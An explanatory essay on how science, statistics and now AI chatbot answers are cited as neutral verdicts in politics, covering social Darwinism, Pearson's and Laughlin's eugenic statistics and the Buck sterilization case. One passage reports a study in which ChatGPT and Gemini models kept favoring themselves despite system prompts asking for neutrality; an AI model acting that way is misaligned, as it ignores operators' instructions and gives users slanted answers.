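# How AI answers are used to claim scientific objectivity in politics

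## What does it mean to call an answer objective in politics?

In political argument, an appeal to scientific objectivity is the claim that science, or some other source outside the dispute, supports one side's program. Politicians and campaigners have cited Darwin's theory of evolution, the statistics of heredity and intelligence tests in this way. They now also cite the answers of large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Most of the disputes concern contested questions, on which informed people disagree because the evidence is unsettled, their values differ, or both.

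It is normal to cite a source without checking it, because nobody can rerun every study. Everyone therefore grants some sources epistemic authority, which means treating their word as a reason to believe something without examining the grounds for it. People usually grant this authority because they consider a source objective, but "objective" has several meanings, and a source can be objective in one sense but not in the others.

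### Accuracy, procedure and neutrality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* treats faithfulness to facts, absence of value commitments and freedom from personal bias as separate ideals of objectivity, each with its own difficulties. Three meanings are enough for discussing political uses of science. Accuracy means that an answer matches the facts. Mechanical objectivity means that someone followed a fixed procedure, so no person's judgment seems to enter the result. Neutrality means not favoring one side of a political dispute.

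An accurate answer need not be neutral. A correct unemployment figure published a week before an election may badly hurt the party in power, and a statistician would have to falsify it to make it equally welcome to both parties. The opposite failure is false balance, where a speaker presents two sides as equally supported although the evidence strongly favors one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Max Weber, notes that a position is not better supported by the evidence just because it is in the middle. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) measures the neutrality of AI responses by asking people what they think of them, but left and right could approve of a false answer in equal numbers.

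A fixed procedure does not guarantee neutrality either. The Nixon administration tied Social Security payments to the consumer price index so that increases would be automatic and no longer a matter of political bargaining. But such an index still rests on the disputed ethical premise that whatever a consumer prefers is better for her.

### How procedure came to stand for truth

The idea that people should trust a result more because nobody's judgment went into it is fairly recent. *The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) traces it through scientific atlases, the illustrated reference books from which anatomists or botanists learn what a typical liver or orchid looks like. Eighteenth-century atlas makers chose their specimens, corrected flaws and sometimes combined several individuals into one ideal figure. They were proud of this because making such choices was the purpose of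 their expertise. From the middle of the nineteenth century, their successors came to see the same judgments as temptations. They adopted the watchword "Let nature speak for itself" and used photographs, tracings and self-recording instruments to follow it.

Daston and Galison conclude that atlas makers, when forced to choose, often gave up resemblance to avoid any suspicion of subjectivity. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of tissue sections in 1927, conceded that drawings often had advantages over photographs. He still preferred photographs, despite their crude colors, and he left the torn edges of his samples in the pictures to show that he had not interfered. Accuracy can also come without mechanical procedure. A 1941 atlas of brain-wave recordings recommended measurements where possible but rated a trained eye more valuable.

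Machines did not remove judgment either. In 1878 Francis Galton, who later coined the word "eugenics", exposed a single photographic plate to portraits of several criminals in turn. He wanted a picture of the criminal type that was free of an artist's imagination, and he praised the composite for its "mechanical precision". The camera did blend the faces without prejudice, but someone had still chosen the faces and decided that a criminal type was worth looking for.

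### Why officials turn to numbers

Atlas makers distrusted their own judgment, whereas government officials face distrust from outside, which is the central subject of the historian Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when their position is weak. They need a rule to point to unless they have enough social standing or political backing to rely on their own judgment. He also argued that much of the influence on quantification ran from commercial and administrative needs into the sciences, contrary to the usual view that public administration adopted it because it had worked so well in physics.

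*Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) retells Porter's main American case, the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorize it. Electric utilities and railroads, which saw public dams and canals as unfair competition, sent representatives to the hearings to criticize the sampling methods, freight forecasts and assumed interest rates. They seldom won, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend its discretion, so it spelled out its methods in more and more detail.

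On the Kings River in California, the Corps competed with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits would decide which agency got the project. Each agency applied its own cost-benefit method, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight lasted more than a decade. Jerome Ravetz (1997) points out in *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, that each analysis corresponded to its agency's mandate. Both agencies followed a procedure, but the choice of procedure had already settled most of the question.

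Ravetz also contrasts Victorian accountants and actuaries (specialists who calculate insurance risks) with American accountants. The Victorians fended off government attempts to impose standard methods on them by offering their own skill and judgment as the safeguard, and they had the standing to be believed. American accountants tried a similar argument in the 1920s and 1930s and largely lost. Porter describes the influence that economists gained through cost-benefit analysis as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence", meaning that people let economists take part in decisions because they didn't seem to be deciding anything.

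Porter's cases are evidence about why officials want impersonal methods, not evidence that the numbers are wrong. He grants that social scientists also had good scientific reasons for adopting statistics. Explicit rules have a democratic merit too, since the railroads could attack the Corps's interest rate only because it was written down. But rules cannot guarantee that the inputs are accurate. Porter's later essay *Our touching faith in numbers* gives Covid-19 as an example. Rules for registering deaths varied from county to county, and a government that tested fewer people would measure fewer cases, so the curve would mislead even if every clerk followed the procedure.

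### From facts to a policy

Even an accurate answer produced by a sound procedure does not establish what anyone should do. The standard statement of this point is in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume remarks that writers on morals start with claims about what is the case and then suddenly switch to claims about what ought to be. The change is easy to miss, and Hume asks for an explanation of "how this new relation can be a deduction from others". Scholars disagree about whether he thought the step impossible or merely unexplained, but the weaker reading is enough for politics. An argument from facts to a policy needs a value premise, a claim about what is good or what people owe each other, and whoever makes the argument should state it.

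The question "Should immigration be cut?" can't be answered until someone specifies which immigration (students, refugees, seasonal workers), from what level and for how long. Then there are factual questions about how a cut would affect the pay of citizens in low-wage jobs, rents, tax revenue and the people turned away. These can be very hard to answer, but evidence bears on them.

Suppose everyone accepts a forecast that a given cut in immigration would raise the pay of low-wage citizens by 2%, lower national income by 1%, and halve the lifetime earnings of each person refused entry (the numbers are invented for illustration). Someone who believes a government owes most to its poorest citizens has a reason to support the cut. Someone who wants the largest national income has a reason to oppose it, as does someone who gives a foreigner's loss the same weight as a citizen's gain. A fourth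 person believes that a people may limit entry to preserve its way of life, and would favor the cut even if the wage forecast were wrong. The forecast alone can't settle their disagreement, because they hold different values. If one of them says that "the data show we must cut immigration", or that the data show we must not, that person has left out the value judgment on which the conclusion depends.

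Facts and values are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Some words describe and evaluate at once; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "dangerous technology" as an example, and "burden on public services" is another. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even accepting a factual hypothesis involves values. Evidence is never complete, so a scientist who accepts or rejects a claim must decide how much proof is enough, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. With a new drug, the possible mistakes are approving one that kills and withholding one that cures. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept or reject anything, since they can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. This helps, but values can still affect the earlier choices of what to measure and how to classify it. The separation of facts from values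 is therefore approximate, but it is good enough to catch a missing premise, which is what most political uses require.

Some participants in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* objected, unprompted, that an AI response prescribed what policies "should" happen when they had expected neutral analysis.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given some text, an LLM computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes the result as reproducing patterns in language data. A claim that appears often in the text can become a likely output whether or not it is true. People decide which text to collect, what to filter out and which sources to count more heavily.

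A system that only continues text is a poor assistant, so developers train it further on feedback. Human raters compare answers and mark the better one, or a second model grades them against principles the developer wrote. Software can often check whether an answer in mathematics or programming is right, but it can't check whether immigration should be cut. The grade for an answer to that question reflects what the raters or the developer consider a good answer.

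When the model is in use, the company operating it adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually do not see. It may tell the model to be brief, avoid opinions or stay neutral, but the model may not comply. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports testing ChatGPT and Gemini models for bias in favor of themselves. Across 1,920 queries, system prompts telling the models to be neutral, or neutral and unbiased, did little to reduce that bias. The bias tested was not political, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is neutral because it was told to be.

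The user's wording also affects the answer. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* (2026), researchers had a model score transcripts of companies' calls with investors for sentiment and intensity of competition. The scores for the same transcripts shifted when the prompt disclosed what the scores were for. A person who asks for "the strongest evidence that immigration lowers wages" has already determined much of what the answer will say.

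Finally, chance affects which answer a user gets. The software usually draws each token at random according to the computed probabilities, and a setting chosen by the operator or developer controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Suppose users ask for a one-word answer on whether to cut immigration, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. If the software uses those probabilities unadjusted, about four users in ten will get "no", and users could post genuine screenshots of opposite answers.

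People's choices therefore enter at every stage, although no person writes the final sentence. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) concludes that an unbiased output is impossible and that one should ask from what position a model's answers come. One can accept the facts above about LLMs without going that far. Measurement is needed to find out whether those choices add up to a slant, a measurable tendency to favor one political side, and an answer may be accurate whatever its origins. The Corps engineers Porter describes had to show their interest rate. An LLM's answer looks just as impersonal as their work, but an opponent who wants to dispute it has no worksheet that reliably sets out the assumptions behind it.

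### Four steps from a question to a verdict

The political cases, old and new, follow the same sequence. Someone frames a question by choosing its wording, categories and options, and a source answers it. Then the answer's assumptions, margin of error and hedges (wording that limits how strong or broad a claim is) are left out, and someone cites what is left as a neutral verdict.

An early example comes from medical malpractice suits. Around 1900, as Daston and Galison recount, American surgeons began to fear X-ray photographs as evidence against them. An operator placed the tube, the limb and the plate, and a slightly different arrangement could exaggerate a deformity. In court, people saw only the picture the apparatus had produced. One doctor expected that some lawyer would claim the picture was infallible and be "listened to approvingly by some judges and juries". Some doctors wanted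 sworn witnesses to testify to where the instruments had stood, and others wanted experts to interpret the image. Either kind of testimony would have helped the jury take the arrangement into account.

Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot which of two tax plans is better for working families. It replies that plan A is better if one cares mainly about take-home pay over the next two years, and that plan B does more for public services. The campaigner posts, "Even the AI says plan A is better for working families." A supporter of plan B can do the same with the other half of the reply. Neither has invented anything, and shortening an answer is often harmless. But here the omitted condition, that one cares mainly about take-home pay, is a value judgment, and without it the answer supports neither plan.

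## How did Darwin's theory come to support opposite political programs?

Natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* (1859), explains how species change without anyone directing the change. Individuals differ, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' differences. Parents also produce more young than can live to breed. An inherited difference that helps its bearers leave more offspring in their environment therefore becomes more common. Suppose one moth in ten carries such a trait, carriers leave 10% more offspring than other moths, and offspring always match their parents. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 10% each generation, from 1 to 9 at the start to about 13 to 1 after fifty generations, when 93% of the moths have the trait.

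In Darwin's theory, a "fit" moth is one that leaves many offspring where it lives. It need not be better in any other way. Tapeworms have no gut and many cave fish have no eyes, yet both are fit for their surroundings. The same arithmetic applies to a trait that makes animals fight and to one that makes them share food. The theory doesn't cover wages or wars, so anyone who wants to draw a policy from it has to add a premise about what is good.

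### Rival programs from one theory

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted a state that did little beyond protecting liberty, and he held this view before Darwin published his theory. In *Social Statics* (1851) he argued against public relief for the poor and attributed the suffering of the idle and imprudent to a "large, far-seeing benevolence". Spencer disliked being called a Darwinian, as Hodgson (2004) notes in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, and in 1893 he argued that natural selection could not adequately explain evolution. He put more weight on the idea that people improve through effort and pass the improvement on to their children. His program rested on the premises that each person has a right to as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else, and that the good of later generations justifies hardship now.

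The Yale sociologist William Graham Sumner supplied the most quoted American version. Around 1880 he said that "the law of the survival of the fittest was not made by man" and that interfering with it could only produce "the survival of the unfittest". According to Bannister's *Social Darwinism* (2006), Sumner knew little or no Darwinism at the time. His real argument was that population presses on resources, an idea of Thomas Malthus's that he had read early on in a popular book of political economy. He adopted the slogan in response to attacks on Malthus and dropped it after several years. "Survival of the unfittest" makes no sense as biology, because whoever survives and breeds under generous poor relief is fit for a society that provides it. Sumner himself observed elsewhere that "rattlesnakes may survive where horses perish". By "unfittest" he meant something closer to "undeserving",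 and his argument needed the premise that hardworking people do not owe the undeserving their support.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian anarchist, drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Mutual Aid* (1902). He collected cases of animals that feed, warn and defend one another, and he read the "struggle for existence" as mainly a struggle against adverse circumstances. This was a fair correction, since cooperation can help animals leave offspring. But a reader could accept all of Kropotkin's evidence and still support a state, because his politics also required the premise that people ought to live by voluntary cooperation, without a state to compel them.

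Socialists found support in the theory too. Marx told Friedrich Engels in December 1860 that Darwin's book provided the basis in natural history for their outlook. Engels was warier by 1875, when he complained to the Russian socialist Pyotr Lavrov that writers had carried the competition of the marketplace into nature and then back into society as an eternal law. The objection is a good one, and it also applies to anyone who finds the class struggle in nature. David Ritchie, a philosopher close to the Fabian socialists, avoided part of the problem by treating institutions, instead of people, as the things that compete and survive. But outlasting another institution does not make an institution more just. Socialists who expected evolution to lead to common ownership still had to hold that it was worth having.

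The American zoologist Vernon Kellogg reported a militarist version of Darwin's theory in *Headquarters Nights* (1917). Kellogg did relief work in occupied Belgium and France during the First World War and spent his evenings with officers at German headquarters. One officer, a biology professor in civilian life, told him that nations compete as species do, and that their struggle must go on because it is a natural law and "should go on" for the salvation of humanity. That "should" is an ethical claim, and it depends on the professor's own premise that improving the species justifies destroying its weaker peoples. Kellogg disguised the professor's name and published during the war, after these conversations had turned him from a pacifist into a supporter of it. His book is therefore good evidence that some educated officers talked this way, but much weaker evidence about why Germany fought.

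Spencer and Sumner both opposed wars of conquest, although later writers often put them in the same category as Kellogg's professor.

### A phrase meant to prevent misunderstanding

Spencer coined "survival of the fittest" in October 1864 as another name for natural selection. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered the process independently of Darwin, preferred Spencer's term. On 2 July 1866 he complained in a letter to Darwin that intelligent readers kept misunderstanding "natural selection." A writer in the *Quarterly Journal of Science* and the French philosopher Paul Janet had both objected that selection requires somebody to do the selecting. Wallace blamed the metaphor and Darwin's habit of writing as if nature chose and preferred things. He thought Spencer's phrase stated the facts plainly, and he crossed out the old term throughout his own copy of the *Origin* and penciled in the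 new one.

In his reply of 5 July 1866, Darwin called "survival of the fittest" an excellent phrase but pointed out that it could not govern a verb. It is hardly English to write that "survival of the fittest preserves a variation", as one can with "natural selection". He also thought the old term was too widely used to withdraw, and joked that its fate would depend on the survival of the fittest. In the fifth edition of the *Origin* (1869), he compromised by keeping "natural selection" but adding Spencer's phrase to the title of the fourth chapter and at thirteen places in the text.

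"Survival of the fittest" removed the imaginary chooser that "natural selection" had suggested, but "fittest" also sounds like praise. The Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* names the theologian James Martineau as one of the first to take the phrase to mean "survival of the better", and Spencer had to defend his wording in 1872. In 1878 the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, one of Darwin's most prominent champions, repeated the phrase and explained it as the "victory of the best". The historian Diane Paul, in *The selection of the survival of the fittest*, asks why Darwin adopted the phrase when it seemed to tie him to Spencer's disputed social theory.

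But better wording would not have kept politics out. On 4 May 1860, four years before Spencer coined "survival of the fittest", Darwin wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell about "rather a good squib" in a Manchester newspaper. It said he had proved that might is right, and therefore "that Napoleon is right & every cheating Tradesman is also right". The *Manchester Guardian* had printed it under the title "National and individual rapacity vindicated by the law of nature", soon after Napoleon III took Savoy. The joke works only if readers can see that success is no justification, but Kellogg's professor later made the same inference in earnest.

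### Virchow against Haeckel

In September 1877 German naturalists and physicians held their fiftieth meeting in Munich. Haeckel spoke on the 18th about the theory of descent, which holds that all species come from common ancestors. He predicted that a natural religion founded on reason would replace church dogma and would trace the human sense of duty to the social instincts of animals. Rudolf Virchow, the founder of cellular pathology and a leading liberal in the Prussian parliament, attacked these views on the 22nd. Haeckel had once been his student and assistant. Neither man heard the other speak, because Haeckel left Munich before Virchow arrived.

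Virchow argued mainly that scientists in Germany had to separate what they had established from what they merely supposed if they wanted to keep the great freedom they enjoyed. He said nobody had proved that humans descended from lower animals, so schools should not teach it as settled. He then asked his audience to picture the theory "in the brain of a socialist", and hoped it would not bring to Germany the horrors that similar theories had brought to neighboring countries. Haeckel took this as a reference to the Paris Commune of 1871.

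How confidently a teacher should present a theory depends on the evidence for it, but its popularity among socialists has no bearing on whether it is true. T. H. Huxley, the English biologist and Darwin's ally, answered Virchow's two arguments separately in his preface to the English edition of Haeckel's reply. He agreed that teachers must distinguish facts from hypotheses. He asked only that Virchow apply the rule to every school subject, including special creation and Noah's flood, for which the evidence was far worse. He condemned the remark about socialists as unscrupulous political warfare and wrote that he had tried and failed to imagine the theory in a socialist's head.

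Virchow's political remark did the damage. In May and June 1878, two men tried to kill the German emperor, and the conservative *Kreuz-Zeitung* blamed the theory of descent for the attacks. Prussia was also preparing a new education law, on which Virchow would be a leading voice. Haeckel finished *Freedom in Science and Teaching* that June and wrote in it that many people now thought Virchow wanted Darwinists out of their university chairs.

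Haeckel argued that the theory implied the opposite politics, when he could have replied that it implied none. He wrote that socialists wanted equal rights, duties, possessions and enjoyments for all, but that individuals differ from birth, and that a more highly organized state requires more division of labor and more unequal rewards. He concluded that any reasonable politician should recommend the theory as an antidote to socialist leveling. If natural selection had any political tendency, he wrote, it "can only be aristocratic", because in every species a small minority flourishes while most perish.

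People who differ in strength and talent can still have equal votes or equal pay, and whether they should depends on what people owe each other. Haeckel assumed that reward ought to follow performance and that the stability of the state depends on it. But in the same chapter he praised the Christian teaching of equality before God and fellow-feeling with the poor as "in the best sense social-democratic", and adopted it into his own natural religion.

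A page after calling Darwin's theory aristocratic, Haeckel warned that applying scientific theories directly to practical politics was dangerous. He conceded that his own political opinions had "no objective value" and said he had overstepped his competence whenever he voiced them. This was a better reply to Virchow than the claim that the theory was aristocratic, and it undercuts that claim. But a hasty reader could quote either page without the other.

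Haeckel quoted another zoologist, Oscar Schmidt, who thought that socialists would try to suppress Darwin's theory if they reasoned clearly. Engels, at least, did not want to suppress it. In his *Letter to Oscar Schmidt, July 19, 1878*, he told Schmidt that socialists had long expected German Darwinists to have to take a position on socialism, and he enclosed his own book relating Darwin's theory to socialism. Virchow was right that socialists were interested in the theory, but their interest was no reason to think it supported socialism.

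### What Darwin and Huxley thought followed

Darwin took Haeckel's side in private. In a letter to Haeckel of 12 February 1879, he called the Virchow affair "lamentable", and on 29 April, after reading the English translation, he wrote, "I agree with all of it." A warm letter of thanks is weak evidence that he thought natural selection aristocratic. In January 1879 an admirer named Carl Kraus had sent him essays on evolution and socialism and asked him to comment publicly. In December Darwin privately told the Austrian traveler Karl von Scherzer, "What a foolish idea seems to prevail in Germany" about a connection between socialism and natural selection.

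Darwin himself did not always keep his theory apart from politics. In a letter of 26 July 1872 to the Swiss jurist Heinrich Fick, he objected that British trade unions wanted good and bad workmen to work the same hours for the same wages. The unions also opposed piece-work, and he feared that cooperative societies would exclude competition too. He called this "a great evil for the future progress of mankind" and hoped that Fick would write about it. Like other political uses of the theory, his argument depends on a value judgment that the theory does not supply. A union member could accept that competition favors the temperate and frugal and still prefer equal pay to whatever progress competition might bring in later generations. Darwin also weakened his own case at the end of the letter by saying that he expected sober workmen to leave more offspring "under any system".

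Both sides quote *The Descent of Man* (1871). Admirers who present a gentler Darwin cite his remark that "selfish and contentious people will not cohere". His accusers cite a passage on asylums, poor laws and vaccination, where he says that civilized societies help the weak survive and have children, and that this must be highly injurious to the human race. A few sentences later he writes that people could not suppress their sympathy for the helpless without damaging "the noblest part of our nature", and that they must therefore bear the bad effects of helping the weak. In *Expelled* (2008), an American film that linked Darwinism to Nazism, the presenter reads out the lines about the weak but stops before those about sympathy.

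The omission reverses Darwin's conclusion, but quoting only the lines about sympathy would be equally misleading. Darwin believed that caring for the weak did biological harm, but he thought sympathy mattered more, and he stated that value judgment openly. His cousin Francis Galton weighed the same supposed harm differently and proposed controlling who had children.

Huxley addressed the general problem in an 1893 Oxford lecture, which he reprinted in *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*. He observed that "fittest" suggests "best", which has a moral flavor, but that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He also argued that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does, so nature gives no reason to imitate one rather than the other. Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence,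 and that it should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

That aim is a value premise, so a follower of Sumner could reject it without making any mistake in biology. Huxley also had to admit that human sympathy evolved, which blurs his contrast between nature and morality. His main point still holds, because cruelty evolved too, and people have to decide which of their inherited inclinations to encourage.

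### How much "social Darwinism" was there?

These political uses are usually called "social Darwinism", though historians dispute how well the term fits. Richard Hofstadter's *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944) made it famous. In Hofstadter's account, American defenders of free markets and rugged individualism relied on Darwin and Spencer first, and imperialists, racists, eugenicists and reformers did so later. College textbooks were repeating this account by the early 1960s.

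In 1979, Robert Bannister argued that most of the evidence for a ruthless Darwinian capitalism came from critics who accused capitalists of it, and very little came from capitalists themselves. Hodgson's search of academic journals is consistent with this. Among more than 42,000 articles and reviews up to 1914, "social Darwinism" appears in nine, while the names of Darwin and Spencer each appear more than 2,400 times. The earliest use he found anywhere is in an 1879 article by Oscar Schmidt, Haeckel's ally against Virchow. Nobody founded a school under that name, and people who used the term nearly always did so disapprovingly.

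Counting uses of the label "social Darwinism" doesn't show how common the ideas were, and Hodgson grants that racist and imperialist ideas existed under other names. Bannister later searched digitized newspapers and magazines for Darwinian phrases and found thousands of references to human society between 1870 and 1900, far more than either side had assumed. Most were decorative, as when writers applied "survival of the fittest" to opera sets and yoga, or a Buffalo doctor used it to sell medicine. Bowler (2009) adds that many scientists of the period doubted natural selection, so it would be surprising if everyone else had based their morals on it. Some British historians reply that counting phrases misses the point, because the theory itself was shaped by the capitalism and imperialism of its time.

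The answer depends largely on what counts as Darwinian. Strictly defined, a Darwinian argument about society concerns who leaves more offspring, not who gets rich. Bannister found only a few such arguments in late nineteenth-century America. The people who made them worried that medicine and sanitation kept the unfit alive, and they usually called for more government control, the opposite of what Sumner wanted. The economist Thomas Leonard argued in 2009 that Hofstadter, who favored economic reform and condemned biology in social science, never resolved the difficulty that many of the reformers he wrote about had justified their reforms with biology.

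Ronald Reagan's opponents used the label "social Darwinism" against him, although he had not cited Darwin to justify his budgets. In 1982 Robert Reich, later President Clinton's labor secretary, wrote a magazine article called "Social Darwinism, Reagan Style". As evidence, he noted that Spencer and Sumner had been popular in the American heartland, around the time and place of Reagan's birth. Walter Mondale opened his presidential campaign the next year by declaring that he believed "in social decency, not social Darwinism". By attributing a discredited science to Reagan, his opponents avoided an argument about what the government owes the poor.

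The bitterest dispute is about the Nazis. Richard Weikart argued in *From Darwin to Hitler* (2004) that German Darwinists weakened the belief that every human life is sacred, and that Hitler made evolutionary progress his highest moral standard. He does not claim that Darwin's theory had to lead to Nazism. Robert Richards replied in *Was Hitler a Darwinian?* (2013) that it did not lead to Nazism at all. He traced Hitler's racial ideas to writers such as Arthur de Gobineau, who published before the *Origin*, and Houston Stewart Chamberlain, who rejected Darwin. Richards cites Nazi library guidelines that banned works like Haeckel's, while Weikart cites Nazi school curricula that taught evolution. Both pieces of evidence are genuine, and the simplest reading is that the regime had no consistent view of Darwin. It did consistently hold that the victory of one race matters more than any person's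 life, a belief that natural selection gives no reason to accept.

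## How did eugenics turn statistics into law?

Eugenics was a program for improving a population by influencing who has children. Francis Galton, who named it in 1883, also invented some of the statistics its supporters later relied on. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he counted the relatives of eminent judges, statesmen and scientists, and found that far more of the relatives were eminent than chance would explain. He concluded that parents pass on ability biologically. But a judge's son in Victorian England also got money, schooling and introductions from his father, and Galton's counts couldn't separate the effects of these advantages from those of heredity.

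In 1888 Galton introduced correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, developed it into the coefficient that researchers still use, which runs from −1 to 1. In 1903 Pearson reported that siblings resembled each other about as closely in teachers' ratings of their ability as in physical measurements, with correlations of about 0.5 for both. He inferred that heredity was equally strong in both. However, siblings share a home as well as ancestors, so two equal correlations can have different causes.

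Galton had advised eugenicists to wait for "the desired fullness of information" before proclaiming a "Jehad", or holy war, against customs that harmed the race. *Statistical Prejudice* quotes this advice from the foreword to *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal that Pearson founded in 1925. Pearson and his colleague Margaret Moul did not follow it in their study of immigration, which also appeared in the journal's first volume.

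### Jewish schoolchildren in London

Pearson and Moul asked whether a crowded country like Britain should permit "indiscriminate immigration". Their data came from the Jews' Free School in East London, where Pearson's Galton Laboratory had examined the children of Russian and Polish immigrants around 1910. Examiners recorded the children's health and cleanliness, and teachers rated their intelligence on a scale Pearson had designed. The tables on intelligence and parents' literacy cover 607 boys and 559 girls. The laboratory examined no non-Jewish children for comparison. Delzell and Poliak (2012) point out in *Karl Pearson and Eugenics* that it used figures other researchers had collected at other times.

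Pearson and Moul concluded that the Jewish children in their study were on average "somewhat inferior physically and mentally to the native population". They said they had approached the problem "sympathetically and as we hope without bias", and that they did not object to the immigrants for being Jewish. They also argued that any errors were "not biased errors", because most of the examiners were Jewish.

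But Pearson and Moul held unwelcome data to a stricter standard than their own data. Published tuberculosis death rates in London were 13.3 per 10,000 for Jews and 17.9 for others. They objected that these figures came from a single district, although their own sample came from a single school. They then cited higher Jewish death rates from two Polish towns, without giving the rates for non-Jews there.

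Pearson and Moul treated the literacy results similarly. Teachers rated 57% of the boys with two literate parents as intelligent or better, compared with 48% of the other boys. For girls the figures were 36% and 30%, a gap that chance could easily produce. Pearson and Moul concluded that admitting only literate immigrants would barely raise the intelligence of the next generation. Their conclusion removed one argument for keeping illiterate people out, but they immediately offered another by asking, "Can an illiterate man make a good citizen?"

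They recommended that Britain admit only immigrants who met a standard of physique and intelligence, and suggested that even then it might be unwise to disregard race. They admitted that this was hard on people facing persecution in Eastern Europe, and proposed that most of them go to Palestine or some other less crowded land. The recommendation depended on the premise that a government should put the quality of its nation's stock before the safety of refugees. Pearson openly held that premise, but measuring schoolchildren could not establish it.

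Critics found the technical faults quickly. In 1922, when Pearson was already lecturing on the results, a letter to the *Jewish Chronicle* questioned intelligence ratings for children who spoke another language at home. The school's headmaster said he had not known that the study concerned immigration policy. In 1927 Mary Davies and A. G. Hughes tested Jewish and non-Jewish children from the same schools and similar social classes, and the Jewish children did better in many categories. Britain had already restricted immigration in 1905 and 1919, so Pearson and Moul were at most defending existing controls. In the United States, a eugenicist's figures reached the committee writing the law.

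### The "expert eugenics agent"

Harry Laughlin was superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, which collected family histories to trace the inheritance of defects. In April 1920 he told the House Committee on Immigration and Naturalization that immigrants were future parents, and that the government should examine their hereditary qualities before admitting them. The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, already wanted much tighter limits on immigration. According to *'Not the race of Dante'* (Mezzano, 2009), after the testimony he made Laughlin the committee's "expert eugenics agent" and asked him to study the matter further.

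Laughlin presented his results in November 1922, after surveying prisons, hospitals for the insane and other public institutions. *Analysis of America's Modern Melting Pot*, his published testimony, gave each nationality a quota of inmates proportional to its share of the whole population. Italian-born people made up 1.46% of the population in the 1910 census, so their quota in 93 institutions with 84,106 inmates was about 1,230. Laughlin counted 1,938, or 158% of the quota. For crime, he reported that immigrants from Great Britain filled only 38% of their quota and those from northwestern Europe as a whole 84%, while the percentages for southern European groups were high.

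Laughlin attributed these gaps to "real differences in the inborn values of the family stocks". Johnson called the data "biologically and statistically thorough" before Laughlin had finished explaining them.

A count of inmates can't show that their troubles are hereditary, and Laughlin's quotas didn't compare groups fairly. Joseph Gilman, of the University of Pittsburgh's business school, pointed out in 1924 that Laughlin had not adjusted for age or sex. Suppose that 1% of men between twenty and forty are in prison, whatever their origin, and that nobody else is. If such men make up 15% of the general population but 30% of a small immigrant group, that group will fill 200% of its quota without being any more criminal. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) recounts that Gilman also objected to comparing inmates in 1921 with the population in 1910. Immigrants who had arrived in between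 could appear among the prisoners but not in the population used to set the quota. Laughlin had already defended the older census in his published testimony, arguing that newcomers take time to get into prison. That would justify some adjustment, but it doesn't show that eleven years was the right amount.

Herbert Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, asked whether the proposed law followed from the evidence. The 1921 immigration act had capped immigration from each European nationality at 3% of its population in the United States in 1910. Restrictionists wanted to use the 1890 census instead, because fewer southern and eastern Europeans had arrived by then. Jennings calculated that this change would admit fewer immigrants who were criminal, tuberculous or feebleminded but more who were insane, epileptic or dependent on charity, leaving the total practically the same. Even a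 legislator who believed that immigrants were a source of "defectives" therefore had no reason to prefer the 1890 census.

Jennings published his criticism in *The Survey* in December 1923, and the committee let him testify briefly in January. In March Laughlin told the committee that Jennings had come "to the same main biological conclusion" as he had, a claim Mezzano calls a gross distortion. Congress passed the Immigration Act that spring, with quotas of 2% based on the 1890 census. Italy's annual quota fell from about 42,000 to under 4,000.

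Ludmerer's *Genetics and American Society* (1972) describes the 1924 act as the American eugenics movement's one major nationwide success. But restrictionists had campaigned for decades, and economic worries had dominated the debate over the 1921 law. Laughlin's figures probably did more to justify the 1924 act than to create the demand for it, as did the Army intelligence tests, whose influence historians dispute. The figures let the act's supporters present a preference for some nationalities as a finding about heredity.

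### From a model law to compulsory sterilization

Laughlin's other project was sterilization. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilization law in 1907, and other states followed, but courts struck down several of the laws and officials often ignored the rest. In 1922 Laughlin published a model law designed to survive legal challenges. It provided for hearings and appeals but covered a very broad class of "socially inadequate" people, including the feebleminded, the insane, the blind, the deaf and paupers. Virginia adapted it in 1924, and the superintendent of a state institution chose Carrie Buck, an eighteen-year-old inmate, for a test case.

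The state justified the operation by arguing that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all feebleminded. Laughlin, who had never met Buck, wrote an opinion that her condition was hereditary. A social worker testified that the baby, then a few months old, had a look that was "not quite normal". Buck's lawyer had helped to found the institution that wanted to sterilize her, and he called no witnesses. The historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck's daughter had made the honor roll at school. Buck said that she became pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her. Her foster parents then had her committed.

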